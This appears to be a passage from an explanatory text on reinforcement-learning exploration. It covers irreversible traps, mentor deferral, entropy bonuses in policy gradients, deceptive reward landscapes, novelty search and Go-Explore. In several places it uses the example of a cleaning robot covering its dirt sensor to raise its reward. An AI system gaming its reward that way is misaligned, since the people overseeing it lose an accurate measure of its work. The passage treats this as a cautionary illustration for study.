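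| Delayed Q-learning | Starts with high values and lowers them only after many samples | Poor actions, roughly states × actions / (κ⁴(1 − γ)⁷) | Initial values at least as high as the true ones |

Polynomial bounds can still be very large. For the 20-choice chain, with κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the R-max formula gives about 9 × 10¹³ poor actions, far more than random play would need. But with a longer chain of 100 choices, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ poor actions, while random play needs about 10³⁰ episodes. These are worst-case limits, and optimism can be much faster on an easy problem such as the chain.

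The bounds for many-state problems grow with the number of states, which is often exponential in the number of features. A hundred on-off features, for example, make about 10³⁰ states. The bounds also assume that the learner can tell which state it is in. In discounted problems, as Kearns and Singh explain, a learner cannot make up for its early mistakes, so E3 guarantees near-optimal return only from the state where it ends up, which may be much worse than the one where it started.

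### Mistakes that cannot be undone

GLIE exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Under a GLIE schedule, the robot with the wet mop will, with probability 1, either put it in the electrical outlet or eventually stop carrying it there. If the robot had to choose at every step whether to put the mop in the outlet, ε = 1/t² would give it a 36% chance of never doing so through a random action. With ε = 1/t, that chance would be zero because the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, which is also the condition that guarantees enough exploration.

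Directed exploration does not solve the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that can find out only by trying cannot tell them apart beforehand. Theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming a communicating problem or periodic resets. Others compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state, so a learner in Hell counts as performing optimally even though its reward stays low.

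Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the problem extends beyond finite tables. Their theorem concerns *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents, meaning that in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the agent's expected future reward approaches, with probability 1, the best available from its current position. The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward does not approach the maximum possible.

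Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed number of steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being unable to destroy itself.

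For the proof, suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again. There is another computable environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to perform well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at n attempts, whatever n is. It therefore tries every course of action infinitely often, including any that could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being fatal, the probability of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and the probability of surviving infinitely many is zero.

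A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that meet the standard only on average over time, such as one that samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the real one. The theorem does not cover ε-greedy learners, which are not optimal in every computable environment. They fall into traps for the simpler reason that the mop example shows.

How bleak the theorem is depends on what "inaccessible" means in practice. Covering the outlet makes the accident inaccessible without losing anything of value. Cohen and colleagues accept that being unable to destroy itself does not incapacitate a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before destruction became inaccessible to it. That is plausible for an agent with broad powers, but the theorem is compatible with a safe outcome for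 a machine in a well-designed enclosure.

An agent can avoid the theorem by giving up the guarantee of optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can take a guaranteed reward of ½ or try an action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Trying that action early is worth the risk. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

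### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps probabilities for what the environment is like and how the mentor behaves, and it is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. They proved that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Deferral fades because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much information it can gain.

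An experiment compared Mentee with three asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the other agents and its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The proof requires the mentor's true policy to be among those Mentee considers possible. The full version of Mentee reasons about every computable environment, so the experiment used a much simpler version. Cohen and colleagues also stress that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief. It may also surpass its mentor, but only in training reward, which the cleaning robot could raise by covering the sensor.

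In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They then assumed that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class and that advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Under these assumptions, the agent's extra probability of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. This limits the total risk across all steps, which matters because a 0.1% risk per step leaves only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe.

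The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to earning reward in environments with permanent traps and infinitely many states. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap is still judged against what the mentor would have earned from the start. The bound on total loss grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of time steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. At that rate, halving the average loss with ten dimensions takes about four million times as many steps.

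### Beyond the table

In most modern systems, a neural network replaces the table. Changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the argument that repeated updates bring all tables together no longer applies. Suppose every reward is zero, and a function with a single adjustable number w assigns the value w to one state and 2w to the next. The correct w is zero, but with γ = 0.9, an update in the first state moves w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from zero. Unless updates elsewhere pull it back, w grows without limit, however thoroughly the learner explores.

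Singh and colleagues proved their theorem only for tables and did not address function approximation. Proofs that do cover it need assumptions that a table would make unnecessary. Dann and colleagues assume that the set of available functions contains the true Q*, and that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Their main analysis also assumes that the learner finds the exact best fit to its data in every round. It covers only a fixed ε, and they leave decaying schedules to future work. They note that the directed methods with good worst-case bounds for general function classes require optimisation or sampling that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

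A learner that cannot observe the full state may use the same row of the table for different places. If two corridors look the same to the robot but the mess is to the left in one and to the right in the other, the count n(s) combines visits to both, and no schedule can make their shared row correct for both. The learner may also fail to observe timing. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an environmental feature that appears only at exponentially growing intervals. A learner with ε = 1/t may never explore at the right moments to discover it, and if ε falls more slowly, the learner can still miss an even rarer feature.

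## Entropy bonuses and policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. Each small step goes in the direction that raises expected return fastest. If the methods can compute that direction exactly and training can begin in any state, they eventually reach the best training score without an exploration schedule, but this can take exponentially long. An entropy bonus speeds up training but changes the objective, so the bonus has to be gradually reduced, and the known guarantees weaken as it shrinks.

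### The gradient for one state

Take a single state with a few actions. The policy stores a number θ(a), its logit, for each action, and chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

This is the softmax form. Expected reward is J = Σ_b π(b) r(b). A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

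∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) (r(a) − J)

An action's logit rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if it is below. The update is scaled by π(a), so the logit of a rare action hardly moves, however good the action is.

Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001. The average reward is 0.8992, which the best action exceeds by 0.1008 and the second-best by only 0.0008. But the policy chooses the second-best action 998 times as often, so each update raises its logit about eight times as much. With a step size of 0.4, the best action's probability therefore falls for about 12,000 updates, to roughly 0.00055, and does not pass one half until about update 50,000. If the first and third actions started with probabilities ten times smaller, this would take ten times as long.

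It recovers because the worst action's probability falls faster. While the policy still occasionally chooses the worst action, the average reward stays below 0.9, so the second-best action does better than average. The average rises above 0.9 once the best action is more than 4.5 times as likely as the worst.

During this time, the policy is crossing a long, nearly flat stretch of the objective with no barrier, and is not at a local optimum. Every action has positive probability as long as the logits are finite, so the gradient can be zero only if all the rewards are equal.

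Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that learning speed can depend heavily on the initial policy. With three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy with initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from choosing the second action almost every time. In a run with five actions, the policy chose a suboptimal action almost every time for about 8 million updates.

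### What the bonus changes

The weight of the entropy bonus, τ, acts as a temperature. The bonus has the same effect on the gradient as adding −τ log π(a) to the reward of each action a, so less probable actions get a larger addition. With τ = 0.2, an action with probability 0.001 gets an extra 1.38, and one with probability 0.998 gets an extra 0.0004.

| Action | Reward | Probability now | Push without bonus | Push with τ = 0.2 | Probability at the new optimum |
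|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | +0.00010 | +0.0015 | 0.620 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.998 | +0.00080 | −0.0020 | 0.376 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.001 | −0.00090 | +0.0005 | 0.004 |

The entropy bonus reverses the gradient's direction for the second-best action, so the policy leaves the corner of the probability simplex. But training now moves toward the Boltzmann policy at temperature 0.2, which chooses the best action only 62% of the time.

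A constant low temperature is not a good compromise here, because a temperature high enough to get the policy out of the corner quickly is too high for the final policy. At τ = 0.02, the optimum gives the best action a probability of 99.3%, but from the same starting point the gradient still raises the second-best action more than twice as strongly as the best one.

The same reversal happens if the cleaning robot chooses directly among its five behaviours. Suppose it cleans properly (C) with probability 0.996 and does each of the others, including covering its dirt sensor (E), with probability 0.001. Without an entropy bonus, the policy gradient raises C's logit about three times as fast as E's, and the robot at first becomes even more likely to clean. With a bonus at temperature τ = 1, the gradient lowers C's logit and raises E's the most. As τ falls, the robot settles on covering its sensor.

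### Guarantees with exact gradients

With many states, the gradient for each logit is

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, which is its value Q(s, a) minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy. Cen and Chi (2023) restate the theorem in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* for any constant step size up to (1 − γ)³/8, which is about one ten-millionth when γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes a separate logit for every action in every state, an exact gradient, and a positive probability of starting in each state.

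The original theorem gave no rate. Mei and colleagues supplied one by proving a lower bound on the gradient. In a single state, the gradient's length is at least π(a*) times the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward, where a* is the best action. If c is the lowest probability of a* during training, the gap after t updates is at most 5/(c²t). When a policy starts with equal probabilities on K actions, the probability of a* never falls below 1/K, so the bound is 5K²/t. With three actions, the policy comes within 0.05 of the best reward after at most 900 updates. From the bad start above, the same formula gives a limit of more than 300 million updates, though 50,000 are enough. Mei and colleagues also proved that the gap cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

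With a constant bonus, the gap shrinks like exp(−Ct), but it is now the gap to the tempered optimum rather than the original one. Convergence is fast because the bonus keeps every action's probability above a positive floor, so no logit freezes. The bonus also makes the gradient larger near the tempered optimum, where it now scales with the square root of the gap. For a gap of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

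Natural policy gradient methods rescale the gradient to remove the factor π(a). In a single state, each update then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η r(a)), where η is the step size, and normalises the results. In the three-action example with a step size of 0.4, the best action overtakes the second-best after about 170 updates. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) write in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that this idea underlies PPO and TRPO, two mainstream training algorithms.

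| Method, with exact gradients | Where it ends | How the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | An optimal policy | In proportion to 1/t, with a constant that can be enormous |
| Softmax gradient with constant bonus | The tempered optimum | Exponentially, at a rate that depends on the rarest action |
| Natural gradient | An optimal policy | At most (log K/η + 1/(1 − γ)²)/t, whatever the number of states |
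| Natural gradient with constant bonus | The tempered optimum | In proportion to (1 − ητ)^t for suitable step sizes |

The tempered optimum's return is at most τ log K / (1 − γ) below the maximum, according to a bound in Cen and Chi. In the three-action example, the bound is 0.22 and the actual loss is 0.04. With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 2.3 out of a possible return of 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the policy collects the bonus at every step.

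### Lowering the temperature

Mei and colleagues analysed two ways to remove this bias in a problem with one state. The simpler one keeps the bonus constant until the best action has become the most likely, then switches it off. The best action then has a probability of at least 1/K, so the plain gradient no longer stalls. Reaching that point takes on the order of exp(1/τ) log((1 + τ)/Δ) updates, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. The factor exp(1/τ) is about 150 at τ = 0.2 and 5 × 10²¹ at τ = 0.02. The designer does not know Δ, so Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off when the policy has almost stopped changing.

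The other way is to lower the temperature gradually:

τ = αΔ / log t

This has the same form as logarithmic cooling in simulated annealing, but with the reward gap in place of the barrier depth. If the policy kept up with the falling temperature, the second-best action would have a probability of about exp(−Δ/τ) = t^(−1/α). Convergence would therefore be faster for smaller α, and faster than with the plain gradient for any α below 1.

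The difficulty is proving that the policy keeps up. Cooling drives the rarest action's probability to zero, and the proof for a constant bonus relied on a positive floor. What Mei and colleagues could prove is an upper bound on the gap with two terms:

K / t^(1/α) + C log t / exp(m₁ + m₂ + … )

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the probabilities of the least likely action at each step up to t. If their sum stays finite, the second term does not shrink, and the bound is useless.

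In the three-action example, Δ is 0.1, and the worst action's probability at temperature τ is about exp(−1/τ), or t^(−10/α). These probabilities sum to infinity only if α is at least 10. But with α = 10, the first term is 3/t^0.1, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps to fall below 0.05. The proof therefore covers this example only for schedules that are too slow to use.

This doesn't show that faster cooling fails. In simulations with ten actions, Mei and colleagues saw the gap close faster than 1/t, and they conjecture that in some cases it shrinks like log t / t^(1/α). They left open the question of decaying bonuses in problems with many states. The schedule also depends on Δ, so a designer needs to know something about the rewards in advance to use it.

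### Beyond tables

A constant bonus also gives exponential convergence in some problems with continuous states and actions, as Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, proved. Their policies replace the table of logits with a weighted sum of fixed features, such as waves of different frequencies, and training adjusts only the weights. The result has four main conditions:

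- For every policy in a broad class, the values Q(s, a), including the bonus, are exactly a weighted sum of the same features, apart from a term that depends only on the state.
- The features satisfy one of two technical conditions, each of which ensures that the bonus penalises extreme weights without limit.
- Training follows the exact gradient continuously, without discrete steps.
- The temperature stays constant and above zero.

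The second condition keeps action probabilities away from zero, as the probability floor does for a tabular policy. The total score improves throughout training, and extreme weights would make it arbitrarily bad, so the weights stay within a finite region where no action's probability comes close to zero. Trigonometric functions and Bernstein polynomials satisfy the condition, but some reasonable features do not, such as hat functions, a standard choice in numerical analysis.

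The first condition is harder to meet. It holds in linear decision problems, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it will not always hold in practice. The result doesn't cover a neural network that learns its own features, and it includes no schedule for removing the bonus.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example of what can go wrong when a policy uses one parameter for several states. There are two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The policy's only parameter is the probability of choosing "right", which is the same in both states.

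Always choosing "right" is optimal when the discount factor is above ½, and the policy can represent this choice. But if the policy almost always chooses "left", slightly raising the probability of "right" makes it occasionally move across, which incurs a penalty of 2, and then return, which incurs another 2. This increases the total penalty, so gradient training lowers the probability of "right" to zero, where it stays.

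Staying put in either state would be the obvious improvement, but it takes a different action in each state, which one shared parameter cannot provide. Bhandari and Russo proved that such traps disappear if the set of policies is *closed under policy improvement*, meaning that picking the best action in each state according to the current policy's values always gives another policy in the set. Their result also requires that training start from a broad enough range of states and that each one-step optimization problem have no suboptimal stationary points.

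If the set is closed only up to an error of ε, any stationary point is worse than the optimum by at most κε/(1 − γ) per step, where κ measures how well the starting distribution covers the important states. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 10, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 per step requires ε to be no more than 0.0001. The set of policies a large network can represent may be nearly closed, but people running ordinary training jobs don't compute ε or κ.

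### Exponentially slow convergence

Li and colleagues showed that the constant in front of 1/t can be so large that convergence has no practical meaning. They constructed decision problems with at most three actions per state in which the plain softmax gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · N^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07. N is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is above 0.96, and N has to be at least proportional to (1 − γ)⁻⁶. The gradients are exact, every state is equally likely as a starting point, and the policy begins with equal probabilities for all actions. The slowness therefore comes neither from noise nor from an unlucky start.

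The problem contains a chain of key states, each of which depends on earlier ones. Until the policy has learned the right action in the earlier states, the best action in a later state looks poor, and its probability shrinks. By the time that action looks good, the policy takes it so rarely that its logit barely moves. The number of updates needed to learn each key state is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four, six and eight places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million, 13 billion and 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

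This lower bound applies to the plain softmax gradient but not to the natural gradient, whose bound does not depend on the number of states. Agarwal and colleagues also proposed a term related to the entropy bonus but stronger, which adds the average of log π(a | s) over all states and actions to the objective. Cen and Chi report that, with a suitable weight on this term, the number of updates is polynomial in the number of states and actions and in 1/(1 − γ). So terms that keep the policy random can greatly reduce the number of updates needed, even when the learner has perfect information and nothing to discover.

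### Where training starts

The gradient in a state is proportional to d(s), the time the policy spends there. If the policy never visits a state, training doesn't change what the policy does there. The theorems deal with this by assuming that training can start in any state.

Agarwal and colleagues measure the quality of a starting distribution μ with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest value over all states of

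(share of time an optimal policy spends in s) / μ(s)

If an optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where one training episode in 10,000 begins, the coefficient is at least 2,000. If no episode begins there, the coefficient is infinite. For policies stored as a table of probabilities, they proved that a policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most this coefficient, divided by 1 − γ, times the improvement that the gradient predicts from the best possible change of policy. A policy whose gradient is near zero is therefore nearly optimal if the coefficient is small, but may be far from optimal if it is large.

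True local optima can appear when the starting distribution is narrow. Bhandari and Russo describe a row of N states in which the agent always starts at the left end and can move one place left or right. Each step carries a penalty of 1 at the left end, 2 in the middle states and 0 at the right end. With ten states and γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 100 for always going left and about 16 for always going right.

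Always going left is still a local optimum. The agent never leaves the first state, so the gradient is zero in every other state. Moving right from the first state leads to a state with a larger penalty, and the policy then goes straight back. Only changing the policy in many states together would help, but the gradient measures the effect of small changes one state at a time.

A constant entropy bonus removes this resting point. It makes the policy give every action some probability, so the agent eventually visits every state in the row, and the gradient can vanish only at the tempered optimum. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability reaches the right end after 90 steps on average, but one that goes right with probability 0.2 needs about 580,000. A bonus that fades after the policy has begun to favor going left may therefore come too late, even though it would have been enough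 at the beginning.

Resetting an agent to arbitrary states is easy in many simulators and often impossible outside them. Bhandari and Russo note that many applied papers assume a diverse set of starting states without drawing attention to it.

### Gradients from samples

The analysis so far has assumed that the learner is given the reward of every action. In practice, it estimates the gradient from the actions it samples, and an unlucky run of samples can permanently skew the policy.

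The usual unbiased estimate of the natural gradient credits the sampled action with its reward divided by its probability and gives the other actions zero. Suppose the rewards are again 1, 0.9 and 0, the policy starts with equal probabilities, and the step size is 1. If the first sample is the second-best action, its probability jumps from 0.33 to 0.88. Two more such samples raise it to 0.95 and then 0.98. The probability that the learner only ever picks this action is about 27%. A smaller step size lowers this figure but cannot bring it to zero.

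*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *committal rate* to describe this danger. If a learner keeps sampling one action, that action's committal rate is the largest κ for which the combined probability of all other actions falls at least as fast as t^(−κ). If κ is above 1 for some wrong action, these probabilities have a finite sum over time, and there is a positive chance that the learner never samples anything else. The same test of whether the sum is finite separates exploration rates of 1/t and 1/t² in tabular learning.

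The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its updates shrink as the policy concentrates on one action, which protects it from settling on a wrong one. The natural gradient's rate is infinite, so although it escapes flat regions quickly with exact gradients, it can settle on a wrong action when it has only samples. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that, without outside information about which action is best, any method that learns from its own samples either converges no faster than 1/t or has a positive probability of never reaching the optimum.

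An entropy bonus limits how strongly the policy can commit to one action. With the natural gradient, it shrinks all the logits slightly at each update. In the example with τ = 0.2, the other two actions keep a combined probability of at least 2%, however often the learner samples the second-best action. If τ then falls like c/log t, this probability falls roughly like t^(−0.9/c). Its sum over all updates is infinite only if c is at least 0.9, the reward of the second-best action. If τ falls faster than this, the learner again risks committing to that action permanently.

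### Why a bonus helps

People usually justify entropy bonuses as a way to explore. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, separate two effects. First, a bonus changes the objective. It can smooth the landscape and remove local optima, ideally without moving the global optimum. This happens even with exact gradients, as in the three-action example and the row of states. Second, a bonus changes the gradient estimate, both by changing the data that the policy collects and by adding a signal of its own. This can make the sampled updates more likely to eventually lead to an optimal policy. If no episode in a batch reaches the only reward, the estimate is zero without a bonus but generally nonzero with one.

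The two effects can require different schedules. A bonus large enough to smooth the objective may move its maximum too far, and one small enough to leave the maximum in place may barely improve the estimate. Entropy is also a crude guide to what the learner should try next because, as Mei and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for the learner's uncertainty. An entropy bonus gives the same reward to an action that has failed a thousand times as to an untried action that the policy is equally unlikely to choose. Count-based bonuses, such as those in UCB1 and MBIE-EB, distinguish between the two.

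Training from samples has another source of randomness, the noise in the gradient itself. A comparison with Langevin dynamics gives it an approximate temperature. Langevin noise has variance 2Th at each step. A gradient step of size η multiplies noise of variance σ² by η, so its variance is η²σ². The two match when

T = ησ²/2

On this reading, a schedule that lowers the learning rate is also a cooling schedule, and larger batches, which reduce σ², cool as well.

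The comparison with Langevin dynamics gives no guarantee for softmax policies, because the theorems assume noise of the same strength everywhere, while the noise in a policy gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. In the three-action example, the variance of the best action's logit gradient is about 160 times smaller at the bad starting point than at equal probabilities. The effective temperature is lowest in the corners of the probability simplex, where a high temperature would help most.

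## Reward landscapes that point the search the wrong way

A search can get stuck at a poor optimum even when it could reach a better one, because nearly everything the learner observes favours staying. Researchers have found several remedies for such deceptive landscapes that work well in experiments, but each relies on knowledge of the task that the reward does not supply. They also count any rise in training reward as success, so a method that led the cleaning robot to cover its dirt sensor would count as successful.

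### A trap made of five bits

The idea of deception comes from genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, often strings of bits, and breed new ones by mutating and recombining the best. Lehman and Stanley trace the first definition to Goldberg in 1987, who called a problem deceptive if combining the short pieces that score well does not lead to the best complete solution.

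Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, analysed deception using functions that depend only on how many ones a string contains. A small function of this type, known as a trap function, has five bits:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The best string is 11111. To see why a search would miss it, fix some of the bits and average the score over all settings of the others:

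| Bits fixed | Average score if they are all 0 | Average score if they are all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

When fewer than five bits are fixed, setting them all to zero scores better than setting them to ones or to a mixture. A climber that always makes the best single-bit change reaches 11111 from only 6 of the 32 possible starting strings.

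Ten of these traps can be joined into a 50-bit string whose score is the sum of their scores. The same climber then finds the best string from about one start in 19 million. The barrier depth is still 4, because the search can cross the traps one at a time, so Hajek's condition on the cooling schedule is the same as for one trap.

A search that knew which bits belonged together could try all 32 settings of each group and finish in 320 trials. Some genetic algorithms try to learn the groups as they run. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao and Gallagher, 2024) gives the first runtime analysis of one such algorithm on joined traps. This approach depends on the problem having separable groups and on being able to infer them from the scores. Lehman and Stanley point out that it loses its advantage when the objective is too uninformative.

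### Why noisy actions rarely help

Suppose the five bits are five successive choices in an episode, with the score given at the end. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that has settled on zeros picks a one at each step with probability 0.05, so it picks five ones in a row about once in 3.2 million episodes. About a fifth of its episodes contain exactly one 1 and score 3, compared with 4 for all zeros. Exploration therefore gives the learner mostly evidence against switching to ones, which is the change it needs to make.

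More noise does not solve the problem. If a policy picks a one with the same probability p at every step, its expected score is

J = 4 − 5p + 6p⁵

Expected reward falls as p, the probability of choosing 1 at each step, rises from 0 to about 0.64, and then increases. A uniformly random policy has p = 0.5 and maximum entropy, yet the gradient still pushes it towards zeros. An entropy bonus can hold the policy near 0.5, but as the bonus fades the policy moves to 00000. A learner with a separate table entry for every sequence of choices would eventually escape under a GLIE schedule, but the number of sequences doubles with each extra choice.

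Reinforcement learning problems rarely come as strings with separable pieces, so Lehman and Stanley use a broader definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escape starts with pushing them together. The definition fits such cases well, but it makes deception depend on the algorithm and the time allowed as well as on the landscape. Lehman and Stanley also cite disagreement about how much deception matters. Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems contain some deception, while other researchers thought the field overemphasised it.

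### Searching for new behaviour

Methods that encourage a varied population, accept some losses or avoid revisiting old solutions can still fail if local optima are everywhere. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, drops the objective altogether:

1. Run each candidate policy and record a short description of what it did, such as where a robot ended up.
2. Measure its novelty as the average distance from that description to the k most similar ones recorded so far.
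3. Breed the next candidates from the most novel ones, and keep a record of past behaviour so that old discoveries stop counting as new.

Novelty search gives robots less reward for reaching a dead end near the exit of a maze after a few have ended up there. Lehman and Stanley found that it solved their maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In harder mazes, novelty search almost always succeeded, while the goal-directed search almost always failed. Novelty search also produced two-legged walkers that travelled significantly further than those from the objective-based search.

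These results depend heavily on how behaviour is described. In the 50-bit problem, describing each string by its number of ones gives only 51 behaviours, one of which is the solution. Describing it by the whole string gives about 10¹⁵, so novelty gives the search almost no guidance. If the best string were an arbitrary pattern with 25 ones, counting ones would not distinguish it from the other strings with 25 ones. Final position works as a description in a maze because the experimenter knows in advance that solving the maze means reaching a particular position.

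Lehman and Stanley call novelty search immune to deception because it ignores the objective, but they also say it is no panacea. It can waste effort when there are endless irrelevant behaviours to try. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, tested it in mazes without outer walls, where a robot can always reach somewhere new by wandering off. Rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal was more efficient than rewarding either alone. This evidence is modest, but it fits the reasoning behind novelty search, which needs the number of distinct behaviours to be manageable.

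Novelty search normally needs many trials because it finds new behaviour by random mutation. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) replaces mutation with a statistical model that predicts a policy's outcome from its parameters. At each step, it draws one plausible version of the model and tries the policy whose predicted outcome is furthest from those already seen. The test was a deceptive maze in which a policy with eight parameters has 300 time steps to steer a ball to the goal. BEACON was the only method to solve the maze in all 20 repetitions. The other methods included different forms of novelty search and a model-based method that pursued reward.

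BEACON needs a meaningful measure of the distance between outcomes. In the maze, this was the distance between final positions. Similar policies must also have reasonably similar outcomes, or BEACON's predictions are useless. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson acknowledge that it cannot reliably find a tiny region of unusual behaviour if nothing nearby indicates it. In that case, a learner can find the region only by broad exploration or luck.

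### Returning to a promising place

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with a different weakness of random exploration. An ordinary learner that once reaches a promising place may not get back there, because every later attempt has to repeat the whole journey with noise at each step. Go-Explore separates the return from the exploration:

1. Keep an archive of the places reached so far and how to reach them.
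2. Choose one and go straight back to it, without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, usually with random actions, and add any new places to the archive.

In the earlier chain of 20 choices, random play succeeds about once in a million episodes. A learner that can restore any point it has reached and then try one random action doesn't have to repeat its earlier correct choices by luck. It needs only about 420 tries on average to complete the chain, even if it picks each point at random from its archive.

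The researchers tested Go-Explore mainly on two Atari games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, in which a player must make long sequences of precise moves before scoring. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it averaged over 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. When the researchers gave it information such as the character's position and room, its average rose above 650,000, and its best score was nearly 18 million. On *Pitfall*, with similar information, it averaged almost 60,000, while earlier algorithms that learned without human demonstrations had not scored above zero.

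On the same game, Go-Explore scored 43,000 without the extra information and 650,000 with it, which shows how much the description of a place matters. Without that information, it shrank each screen to a tiny grey picture and treated matching pictures as one place. A description that is too coarse merges situations that need different actions, while one that is too fine fills the archive with trivial variations.

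The 2019 version also restored saved states of the game, which no one can do with a physical robot. Because replaying a fixed sequence of moves fails as soon as something unexpected happens, a second stage trained a policy to imitate the best sequences despite random disturbances. The 2021 version could train a policy to return to earlier states instead of restoring them, though this gave the policy another skill to learn.

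### Separate policies for exploring and performing

A novelty bonus is a simpler remedy, but it makes one policy both explore and perform the task. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with this. The policy performs badly on the task until the bonus fades. The bonus also changes with every visit, while the policy adapts slowly, so the learner may travel to the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode.

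Their method, DEEP, trains a task policy on the task reward alone and an exploration policy on novelty alone. The learner gathers data by multiplying the two:

probability of action a ∝ π_task(a | s) × π_explore(a | s)

Suppose the task policy gives a familiar action a probability of 0.99 and an unfamiliar one 0.01, while the exploration policy gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The learner then tries the unfamiliar action 16% of the time. After exploration, the designers use only the task policy, so they have no bonus to phase out.

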